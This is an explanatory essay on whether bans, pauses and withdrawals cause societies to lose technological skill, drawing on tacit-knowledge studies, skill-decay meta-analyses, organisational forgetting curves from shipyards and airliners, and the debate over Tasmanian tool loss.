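# Does a society lose the ability to use a technology when it stops using it? Evidence on skill loss from bans, pauses and withdrawals

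## What does it mean to lose the ability to use a technology, and why would that be dangerous?

A society loses the ability to use a technology when its people and organisations can no longer do what they once did reliably, even if the drawings and manuals survive. The loss is usually partial. A firm that stopped making a machine ten years ago can often make it again, but more slowly and with more mistakes. The relearning cost is the time, money and errors involved in getting back to its old standard. Individuals perform worse after a long stretch without practice, which psychologists call skill decay. Organisations also lose know-how as experienced staff leave and routines lapse.

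Restrictions are one reason people stop using a technology. A restriction is any rule or decision that stops or limits work with a technology: a ban, a phase-out, a funding limit, a withdrawal of access, or a pause, which is meant to be temporary. Governments and companies often impose restrictions to make people safer. One argument against restrictions is that they can make people less safe, because those who stop working with a dangerous technology lose the practical knowledge that limited its dangers. This argument is older than the debate over pausing AI development, where it has reappeared, and it applies to any technology that someone might want to stop.

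### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Managing the risks of a technology takes practical knowledge.
2. People gain that knowledge by using the technology.
3. The knowledge decays when they stop.
4. The technology, or the hazard it created, stays in the world or comes back.
5. A restriction can therefore leave a society in more danger than before.

The word "can" makes the conclusion easy to accept but also rather weak. A restriction removes danger as well as skill, since a plant that nobody runs cannot have an operating accident. The argument counts against a particular restriction only if the lost skill adds more danger than the restriction removes. Stopping might therefore be the safer choice even if all four premises are true of a technology.

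Each premise can be tested separately. If practical knowledge matters, competent groups with good documents should fail where experienced groups succeed. If newcomers managed a hazard well from documents alone, stopping use of the technology would do little harm. Safety records that improve as operating experience builds up would support the claim that knowledge comes from use. Any halt during which practice became safer because people spent the time studying, redesigning and writing rules would count against it.

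Tests of individuals after months without practice, and production records from factories that stopped and restarted, can show how much skill is lost and how fast. It also matters whether a maintenance programme, meaning deliberate work to keep an ability alive while ordinary use has stopped, can limit the loss at a tolerable cost. Testing the premise that the technology stays or returns takes historical evidence on whether rivals carried on, whether someone still had to look after stockpiles or waste, and whether the government later lifted its ban. If the hazard has gone for good, losing the skill does not reduce safety.

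### What documents leave out

The case for worrying about lost skills depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody could. If written instructions held everything practitioners know, forgetting would hardly matter, because successors could relearn the technology by reading. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew the distinction between the two in roughly these terms in a study of nuclear weapons, which *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes.

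The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, recounts that Polanyi had a political purpose. He feared state planning of science, and no state could take over and direct knowledge that was so personal.

The sociologist Harry Collins illustrated the point with school algebra. A teacher can say in which week the class learned to "change side, change sign", but not in which week it learned to use the symbol x. The symbol means the same thing in chalk as in print, yet it may stand for a different quantity in the next problem. Anyone who tries to write down the rules for using x ends up listing every use so far, which gives no guidance about the next one.

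Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how this works among experimental physicists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, roughly twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members at length and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

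Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and much had been published by then. They all learned from laboratories that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or sending someone to work there. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved people moving. He twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

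Some of the difficulty came from rivalry between laboratories, which answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian team said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But much of the difficulty came from the experts' own ignorance. In *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) was too high and the laser would not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and copied it, whether or not they knew why it was there.

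The experts could also overstate what was needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

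Collins's study supports only a narrow claim, that once everyone who has done a thing is gone, the records they leave will probably not be enough, and their successors will have to rediscover part of it by trial and error. The study is about how know-how spreads, not how it fades. It is also about getting a device to work, whereas the argument against restrictions needs evidence about keeping people safe. Collins thought he had picked an unusually favourable field, a new one in which scientists had not absorbed the craft as students and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. He did not rule out that some laboratory might build the laser from print or reinvent it. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians, with a more advanced design.

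The time and effort needed to rediscover tacit knowledge vary a great deal. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Iranian engineers, whose uranium centrifuges kept breaking apart, found after some effort that technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before finding the cause. A written instruction to wear gloves is enough to pass on what they learned, so at least some tacit knowledge can be written down. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely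 to stop a weapons programme altogether. It makes early failures more common, raises the cost and lengthens the schedule, and the same is probably true of most technologies after a long halt.

### Which ability, and where people keep it

The ability to use a technology includes at least three abilities: designing and building it, operating it, and managing its risks. A society can lose one of these while keeping the others. Managing risks means finding out what can go wrong, telling serious warnings from trivial ones, and knowing when to shut the technology down. The routines, judgement, rules and institutions people rely on to do this make up the technology's safety practice.

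People can often operate a technology that they couldn't make. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train staff to use it, as Dennis describes, and few of those staff could build one. Managing a technology's risks is closer to operating it, because operators notice an odd reading or a strange noise. But a country can still need to manage those risks after it stops operating the technology. If it closes its plants, it still has their waste, and if it gives up a weapon, it may still have to defend itself against others who have one.

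The distinction matters because the argument predicts harm from losing the ability to manage a technology's risks, while much of the available evidence is about losing the ability to make it. A country that could no longer build a machine without foreign help would have lost something of economic value, but it would not necessarily be in more danger.

The ability to use a technology depends on people, records, equipment and institutions, and stopping use affects each differently. People retire, and a manager who knows their ages can predict roughly when. Records last well, apart from the gaps that the laser builders ran into. Equipment can replace much of the skill that users once needed. Early builders of cyclotrons, the first circular particle accelerators, often could not get one working without a student of Ernest Lawrence, who invented the cyclotron at Berkeley, whereas industrial firms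 today can buy an accelerator from a manufacturer. But an ability that depends on bought equipment lasts only as long as the suppliers do, and a ban takes away their customers.

Institutions are the least visible store of knowledge. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains Collins's view that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any single member, much as a brain's function depends on the connections between its neurones. This kind of knowledge seems to exist in inspectorates, licensing bodies and habits of reporting near misses. Retired inspectors might each remember their own job well and still be unable to re-create the inspectorate together.

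### Wildavsky on safety from error

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, defended the premise that people learn safety through use. Days after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of March 1979, his *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. He wrote that first models are rarely reliable and that users remove the faults as they gain experience, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected.

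His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a general theory with two strategies: anticipation, which means preventing harm before it happens, and resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if the authorities know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience doesn't require that foresight, but it does require a large stock of general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisational capacity. Aaron Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because foresight is usually poor.

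Two passages in the book come close to the argument about lost skill. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), a long review by the sociologist James F. Short, Wildavsky held that much vital knowledge comes only from "trials and use", and that a society has to sample the unknown in small doses to keep its means of coping in working order. The second claim is about skills decaying without practice, but most of Wildavsky's case concerns knowledge that a society never acquires because it forbade the trial. A restriction can cause both kinds of loss, depending on the technology. Pausing a young technology mostly prevents learning, since there is not yet much to forget, while phasing out a mature one puts decades of experience at risk.

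Short granted that long-term safety requires some initial risks. But he argued that scientific study and careful monitoring reveal many hazards without anyone having to discover them by accident, and that public health has benefited greatly from governments looking for hazards in advance. He also doubted that firms' short-term interests lead them to learn from their mistakes in the way Wildavsky assumed. His most important objection here was that industrial abuse of the biosphere might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can undo enough of it to try again. Wildavsky accepted part of this. *Searching for Safety* allows that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm, and favours anticipation where the danger is predictable and the remedy known.

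People have also learned about a risk without any trial. Before the first atomic test in 1945, a calculation by the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists could not check this by experiment, so they calculated again and lowered the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have tended to manage risks better when they understand the causal mechanism well, even if the technology is new. The premise that safety knowledge comes from use is therefore probably true in part, especially for complicated systems whose ways of failing nobody can work out on paper.

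### Joy, Kurzweil and who is left with the expertise

The best-known modern case for stopping centred on errors that nobody can undo. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, wrote about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information. Joy argued that the newer technologies would need only knowledge, which small groups could obtain, and that their products might copy themselves, so one laboratory accident could spread without limit.

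Joy rejected defensive shields because he expected their side effects to be at least as dangerous as the threat. An artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, for example, might itself attack living things. He instead proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons. The United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so a country that pioneers them makes them easier for its enemies to acquire. Joy conceded that verification would be hard and would reduce people's privacy. On this view, losing some knowledge is an intended effect of a ban, not an objection to it.

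The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed about the dangers but not the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, with many separate projects and no central one that anyone could shut down. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) predicted that a broad ban would drive the work underground, beyond ethics and regulation, and leave the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, added that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are relatively easy to detect.

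Kurzweil's reply describes a slightly different danger from decay. Even if defenders forget nothing, people become less safe when defenders stop improving while attackers keep practising, because safety depends on the defenders' lead. His example was the computer virus, which programmers had learned to defend against effectively by dealing with one attack after another. He admitted that viruses do not usually kill anybody, but thought a deadlier threat would bring a stronger response. This does not fully answer Joy's worry that there might be no second attack to learn from.

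The laser study weakens both Joy's and Kurzweil's arguments. Joy supposed that dangerous knowledge can be copied freely once it is out, but Collins's physicists, who had money, training and a stack of papers, could not copy a £2,000 device without help from someone who had built one. If tacit knowledge is that important, a ban also deprives the people who ignore it of help, because an underground group cannot call another laboratory for advice or send a student there for a year. Relying on tacit knowledge to argue that a ban erodes responsible people's skill therefore makes it less plausible that irresponsible people will keep theirs. Kurzweil's prediction holds best where the banned work is easy to do from published instructions, or where the group that carries on is a state with its own laboratories.

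Kurzweil and Joy also disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He said he and Joy differed over how broad relinquishment should be. Breadth also affects whether skills survive, because under a narrow ban people in related fields can keep practising most of the same techniques, while a ban on a whole field may leave nobody practising them.

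### Four questions for every case

Since so much turns on particulars, it helps to put the same questions to each historical case.

- **What stopped?** A halt to production, to testing, to operation or to research takes away different kinds of practice, and official names can mislead. A "ban" may leave most of the work untouched.
- **Who kept practising?** The answer may be rivals abroad, a neighbouring industry, a maintenance programme at home, people working illegally, or no one. It decides whether there is still somebody to learn from.
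- **What did people lose?** Here it is necessary to separate making, operating and managing risks, and to separate forgetting from learning that never took place. Accident records are a poor guide by themselves. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, began from the puzzle that risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States, and asked whether the country had been lucky or had protected itself. A quiet decade after a restriction raises the same doubt.
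- **What did recovery cost?** The cost includes time, money and the errors made on the way back, some of which may have hurt people. If a society restarted within months and without accidents, its loss was small, however many experts had left. Where nobody has tried to restart, the cost is unknown, and predictions of it often come from people with a stake in the answer.

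## How quickly do people and organisations forget what they stop doing?

Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than sixty years, usually by training people on a task, testing them, and testing them again after a gap. Since 1990 economists have looked for organisational forgetting in production records. The results rule out some of the more extreme claims on both sides, but they vary so much with the task, and with what happens to the staff, that no single rate of forgetting is likely to fit every technology.

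### Individuals

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 178 results covering 8,719 people. For each result, they divided the change in average score between the end of training and a later test by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The average loss was 0.95 standard deviations, so the average person did worse on the later test than about 83% of the group had done when training ended.

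| Gap without practice | Number of results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

The losses don't rise steadily with the gap. People who waited one to two weeks had apparently forgotten more than people who waited over a year, probably because studies with different gaps used different tasks. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year, which matter most for a ban. For these longest gaps the paper's discussion gives a loss of 1.4, which means that the average person had fallen below about 92% of the group's earlier scores. The discussion wrongly describes people as performing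 at less than 92% of their former level, which suggests a much smaller drop.

A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It treated the length of the gap as a continuous variable instead of sorting it into bins. The loss did grow with time, by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers scored accuracy and by 0.06 when they scored speed or a mixture of the two. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed measures.

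By contrast, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which pooled 111 effects from 35 manuscripts, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between loss and the length of the gap. The 2025 figures deserve more weight because they rest on about ten times as many effects, but they average very different tasks and are a poor guide to any particular job.

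The type of task makes a large difference to how much skill people lose. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The loss was 0.32 when studies measured speed and 1.00 when they measured accuracy, although the speed results covered only 637 people. This pattern is bad for safety because someone returning to a control room after a year might work at nearly the old pace while making more mistakes, and neither the operator nor a supervisor who checks only speed would necessarily notice.

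Tasks that consist of a sequence of steps may be especially easy to forget, but the evidence conflicts. The laboratory study *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* suggests that forgetting may be negligible for continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, but considerable for procedures, such as operating a computer. Its subjects spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus, and repeated the task up to 114 days later. The experimenter measured forgetting as the extra time their first four attempts took on their return, beyond what their earlier learning curves predicted. Forgetting depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, but not on how quickly they had learned. Arthur and colleagues, using a similar distinction, found more loss on continuous tasks than on tasks made up of separate steps.

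It is unclear how far these findings apply to experienced professionals. The typical study trained people on something new and then gave them no further practice. Overlearning, which means practising beyond the point of first getting a task right, should protect a skill, but 83% of the results that Arthur and colleagues collected included no information about it. A pilot with 10,000 hours of flying has overlearned the job to a degree that no experiment can reproduce. Reactor operators returning from long shutdowns and endoscopists who have worked with an AI aid are more like the people a restriction would affect than the participants in these studies are.

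Arthur and colleagues had in mind military reservists and disaster teams, who train for things they may not do for years. Many safety skills are also rarely needed, even when a technology is in full use. An operator may never face the accident that the emergency procedures cover, and keeps those skills through drills. A ban on operation takes away daily practice in running the plant, but it takes away much less practice in handling a meltdown, because operators had hardly any outside drills. The decision to ban operation is separate from the decision to continue or end the drills.

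### A formula for organisational forgetting

Economists start from the learning curve. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed for each aircraft fell as a manufacturer built more of them, by about 20% with every doubling of the total. This is an 80% learning curve, because each doubling brings the requirement down to 80% of what it was. As a formula, the labour needed for one unit is

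L = A × E^(−b)

where E is experience, A is the labour needed when E is 1, and b sets the speed of learning. On an 80% curve b is about 0.32. Wright, as Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out, was careful not to call this a learning curve. Costs can fall as output accumulates for reasons other than learning, and that caution turns out to matter a good deal.

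In the traditional version E is simply the number of units built so far, and a unit built twenty years ago counts as much as one built last month. To allow for forgetting, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed the definition in 1990 to

E(t) = d × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

where q is the month's output and d is the share of experience that the organisation keeps from one month to the next. If d is 1, it forgets nothing. If d is 0.96, it loses 4% of its experience every month and has to replace it by producing more.

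The formula implies that when a factory produces at a constant rate, its experience levels off at q/(1 − d), where each month's output only just replaces what the factory forgets. That is 25 months' worth of output if d is 0.96 and four months' worth if d is 0.75, however many decades the factory has been running. A very low d therefore implies that long experience is worth almost nothing even if production never stops, which is a reason to doubt very low estimates.

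The formula does not refer to people, so d would fall whether workers forgot their skills or remembered everything and took jobs elsewhere.

### Estimates from ships and airliners

Argote, Beckman and Epple used records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War to estimate how quickly the yards lost experience. Kingcnut's *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes the economist César Hidalgo, who gives their estimate as 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year.

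Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses data better suited to this question. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, at rates that swung between 4 and 42 a year with the chaotic airline market of the 1970s, and recorded the direct labour hours for each one. The hours for the first 112 aircraft look like a textbook learning curve, falling to 226,000 for the 112th, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then output slumped and the hours rose, reaching another peak at aircraft 181, completed in March 1980, when output had recovered.

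The traditional learning curve cannot produce that upturn. Adding the parameter d reduced the model's squared error from 12.9 to 2.9, and Benkard's preferred estimate for d was 0.96, so 61% of experience survives a year. Because a lucky improvement in productivity could itself lead Lockheed to build more aircraft, the estimates rely on changes in output caused by outside factors, such as the oil price and world GDP.

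Benkard attributes the loss more to workers leaving or changing jobs than to individuals forgetting. Lockheed laid workers off in the slump and often couldn't rehire them. Its union contract also let senior staff "bump" junior ones out of their posts, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn afresh. Benkard thought an annual loss of 39% was too high for an individual's skills but plausible for a firm with this much turnover.

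Two later studies found much less forgetting. Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) used new data from the National Archives on the wartime shipyards and concluded that the rate of forgetting was far lower than earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Hidalgo's account puts Thompson's figure at 3% to 6% a month. Both could be right if the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero, but the practical difference is large. A yard loses half of its experience in about eleven months at 6% a month and in just under two years at 3%, while at zero it loses none.

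The second study, *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, 2012), concerns strikes. It argued that forgetting is overstated and that simpler explanations fit the data at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. According to *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011), they compared the costs of MD-80s and L-1011s before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers replaced the striking workers on the production line, so part of the organisation kept practising.

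They then modelled production with several factors that earlier studies had left out, including shortages of parts. Airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes demanded replacement parts immediately, and the factory took them from unfinished planes. With these factors included, the model closely matched the MD-80's costs without assuming organisational forgetting. They had no record of parts shortages for the L-1011, so they used a proxy, and the role of forgetting again shrank.

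### Why the estimates differ

Researchers infer organisational forgetting from labour hours that rise after output falls, attributing to it whatever their other variables don't explain. A study that omits another cause of the rise will therefore tend to overestimate forgetting. For example, when Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011 in 1978, only about 70% of the workers' experience with the older versions carried over. Benkard's estimate of forgetting was higher before the model allowed for this, because the estimate also counted the disruption of a new product as forgetting. Thompson controls for changes in the mix of ships to deal with the same problem.

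Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, add that workers can make mistakes by applying habits from one product to another, and that researchers using a careless model would also count these mistakes as forgetting. In ten years of weekly records from a plant making high-technology components, they found no sign that the plant's knowledge faded. Argote and Epple, who had helped to start this line of research in 1990, both co-wrote the paper. The paper's literature survey lists six studies with significant forgetting and two with little or none. It also treats the rate of forgetting as varying between organisations, which seems a better reading than supposing that one group of studies must be wrong.

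The rate of forgetting is harder to estimate when production is steady. Benkard observed that records from a military programme with smooth output might fit 20% learning with no forgetting just as well as 25% learning with 5% forgetting. Distinguishing the two requires large swings in output, which the L-1011 had. Benkard's estimate is therefore the most informative of the group about what happens when production falls, even if parts shortages account for some of the measured forgetting.

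The strikes are weaker evidence against Benkard than they look. The machinists' strike at Lockheed covered the last three months of 1977. With d at 0.96 and the steeper learning curve that Benkard estimated alongside it, three months without production would raise labour per aircraft by only 8% or 9%, so a slight rise in costs is roughly what both sides would expect. The strikes are strong evidence against the 25% monthly loss at the top of the early shipyard range, which would have raised labour by about a third even on an 80% curve.

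Strikers also return to their own jobs after a few months, whereas Lockheed's laid-off workers often never returned. At these two companies, the managers strikers came back to had been building aircraft in the meantime. A pause or ban resembles the strike if the team stays on the payroll and the layoff if the team scatters, and the same official wording could lead to either. Any maintenance programme would aim to raise d, which Benkard suggested a firm might be able to do, presumably at some cost.

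### What a two-year stop would do

If a factory stops production for 24 months and keeps a fraction d of its experience each month, it restarts with d^24 of the experience it had. With d at 0.96, that is about 38%. On an 80% learning curve, labour per unit is then multiplied by 0.38^(−0.32), an increase of about 37%.

| Share kept each month (d) | Experience left after 24 months | Labour per unit at restart, on an 80% curve |
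|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no forgetting) | 100% | unchanged |
| 0.97 | 48% | 27% higher |
| 0.96 | 38% | 37% higher |
| 0.94 | 23% | 61% higher |
| 0.85 | 2% | 3.5 times as high |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 9.2 times as high |

In the middle of the table, the factory forgets most of its experience but needs only moderately more labour. The learning curve is steep at first and then flattens, so the first losses of experience add less labour than later ones. On an 80% curve, a factory that has built 1,000 units and forgets half of that experience needs only 25% more labour per unit.

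The result depends on the learning curve as well as on d. The L-1011 data gave a steeper curve than Wright's, with labour falling by 35% to 40% for each doubling of experience. On that curve, with the same d of 0.96, a two-year stop would raise labour per aircraft by 84% to 106%. The table combines Benkard's rate of forgetting with the standard 80% curve, so it shows a smaller increase than Benkard's own model would give.

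Recovery takes longer than the stop. If the factory had been running steadily before the halt and goes straight back to its old rate, the formula with d at 0.96 implies that it still needs about 17% more labour per unit after a year and 9% more after two. The total labour spent on relearning is the sum of these extra hours. The first months could go better, because the formula doesn't account for returning staff who pick up old skills quickly, as the strikers seem to have done. They could also go worse, because the calculation is based on slowdowns at Lockheed, which never stopped for two years. It therefore leaves out losses such as a supplier going bankrupt or the departure of the last person who knew how to adjust a machine.

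The bottom row is barely credible. After a two-year halt, a yard with d at 0.75 would need nine times as much labour per ship as before, even though it would still have its drawings, its cranes and some of its old staff. For many yards, that would be more labour than their first ship took. People who say a short pause throws away decades of knowledge are assuming a loss close to the one in this row, and the better data don't support it.

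### From cost to safety

All of these estimates measure labour, and a factory can save labour in ways that make its product more dangerous. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997) found that this had happened at Calship, one of the largest wartime yards. Economists had long treated the yard's rising output per worker as a classic case of learning, but the increase was strongly associated with more capital equipment and lower quality. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten the lives of its crew. Part of the apparent gain in skill came from a greater willingness to build ships that might crack. If such a yard had later spent more hours on each ship and built safer ones, an economist might have recorded the change as forgetting.

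Rocket launches provide better evidence about safety, because each one succeeds or fails in public. In 2010 Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai compared how past successes and failures affected the later performance of organisations in the orbital launch industry. The organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and lost what they had learned from success more quickly. The size of a failure mattered too. According to the University of Colorado Denver's press release about the study, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run.

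This gives some support to Wildavsky's claim that people become safer through trial and error, and casts doubt on how much a run of successes can teach about safety. An organisation under a ban has no new failures to learn from, but the study also suggests that the lessons of past accidents are the part of its experience most likely to survive a halt. One plausible reason is that an exploded rocket leads to an inquiry, a redesign and a new rule, which remain after the engineers involved have left. Nobody investigates a launch that went well, so what the staff learn from it is habit, which is lost when they leave.

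The L-1011 figure of 4% a month mostly measures the loss of the second kind of knowledge, the fluency that workers gained by building one sound aircraft after another. The lessons of accidents probably fade more slowly. The figure may be about right for everyday safety knowledge, such as what a machine sounds like when it is running properly, which nobody writes up because nothing went wrong.

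## Have whole societies lost technologies they once had?

Factories and trainees that stop for a year or two lose some of their skill but can usually regain it. A much stronger claim is that a whole society can lose a technology, so that nobody in it knows how to make or use it. Most discussion of this claim starts with Tasmania.

### Tasmania and the size of the learning pool

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when dry land still connected it to Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea cut them off from the mainland, leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans met the Tasmanians in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

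The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills, rather than never having acquired them. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) reports that the Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites around the same time. But the stone tools became slightly finer, so any explanation has to allow some skills to decline while others improve.

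Henrich's explanation is that people learn difficult skills by copying the best practitioner they can find, and most copies are worse than the original. Now and then, through luck or experiment, a learner ends up better than the teacher. A large group will probably contain at least one such learner, whom the next generation can copy. A small group may contain none, and its skill slips a little each generation. As a formula,

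Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

- Δz̄ is the change in the group's average skill from one generation to the next.
- N is the number of people who learn the skill from one another.
- α is how far a typical copier falls short of the person copied.
- β is how widely the copiers' results vary.
- ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

The derivation, which Alex Mesoudi's tutorial *Model 9* sets out, has two steps. The best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's mean. The people who copy that person end up, on average, α − βε below him or her. Average skill rises if the first quantity is larger than the second, and falls if it is smaller. The two are equal at a critical population of

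N* = e^(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to copy. The critical population is about 620 learners for a skill with a ratio of 7 and about 4,550 for one with a ratio of 9. With 5,000 learners, both skills improve. If the pool shrinks to 1,000, the easier skill still improves, but more slowly, while the harder one declines by about 1.5β every generation. This would explain why stone tools improved while bone tools disappeared, if bone tools were harder to make.

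Henrich put N for Tasmania at 800 to 1,000. He started from an estimated 4,000 inhabitants, halved it because men and women did different work, and left out children and, for the lower figure, older people. At that size, any skill with a ratio of α to β above roughly 7.3 to 7.5 should decay. But he had no measurements of α or β for any Tasmanian tool, and hoped archaeologists would estimate them by experiment. Because the critical population grows exponentially with the ratio, a modest error in the ratio changes that population by thousands of people. The model explains well how a society could lose a skill, but archaeological evidence is needed to establish whether the Tasmanians did.

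### Did the Tasmanians forget?

The anthropologist Dwight Read thought the Tasmanians had enough tools for what they were doing. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argued that people consider how long a skill takes to learn, and that the Tasmanians more likely dropped skills because they had changed how they got their food than because they had run out of experts to imitate.

Henrich had already answered earlier versions of this argument by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which lies farther south than Tasmania but has a similar climate and prey. Its inhabitants used bows, barbed fishing spears, nets and sewn clothing, all of which the Tasmanians lacked. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with the mainland. The comparison makes it hard to believe that nets and warm clothes would have been useless in Tasmania, but the Tasmanians may never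 have had some of these technologies. Henrich wrote that they had "likely lost, or never developed" most of the items on his list, and that the difference did not affect his argument. It does matter here, because technologies the Tasmanians never had are not evidence of skill loss.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Tasmanians made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women towed by swimming beside them. If a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first, bone points should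 have been among the last things Tasmanians stopped making.

Some of the other supposed losses are doubtful too. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, although Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop. The archaeologist Rhys Jones, on whose work Henrich drew heavily, also claimed in 1977 that the Tasmanians had lost the ability to make fire. According to Taylor's *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania* (2008), he had no archaeological evidence for this.

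The critics also attacked the model. Vaesen and colleagues found that if everyone copies only a parent or whatever is most common, population size doesn't affect skill. They added that a group can make up for losing its best craftsmen by practising more. Read and Andersson objected in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the process works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

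Henrich has the stronger argument about copying from parents. If learners copy the best practitioner only a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but leaves the threshold where it was unless p is zero. His argument about Tasmania is more open to criticism. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) conceded that if Tasmanian bands had never exchanged ideas with people across the land bridge, its flooding would not have changed N and his model could not explain the losses. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen's group in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on the Tasmanian case.

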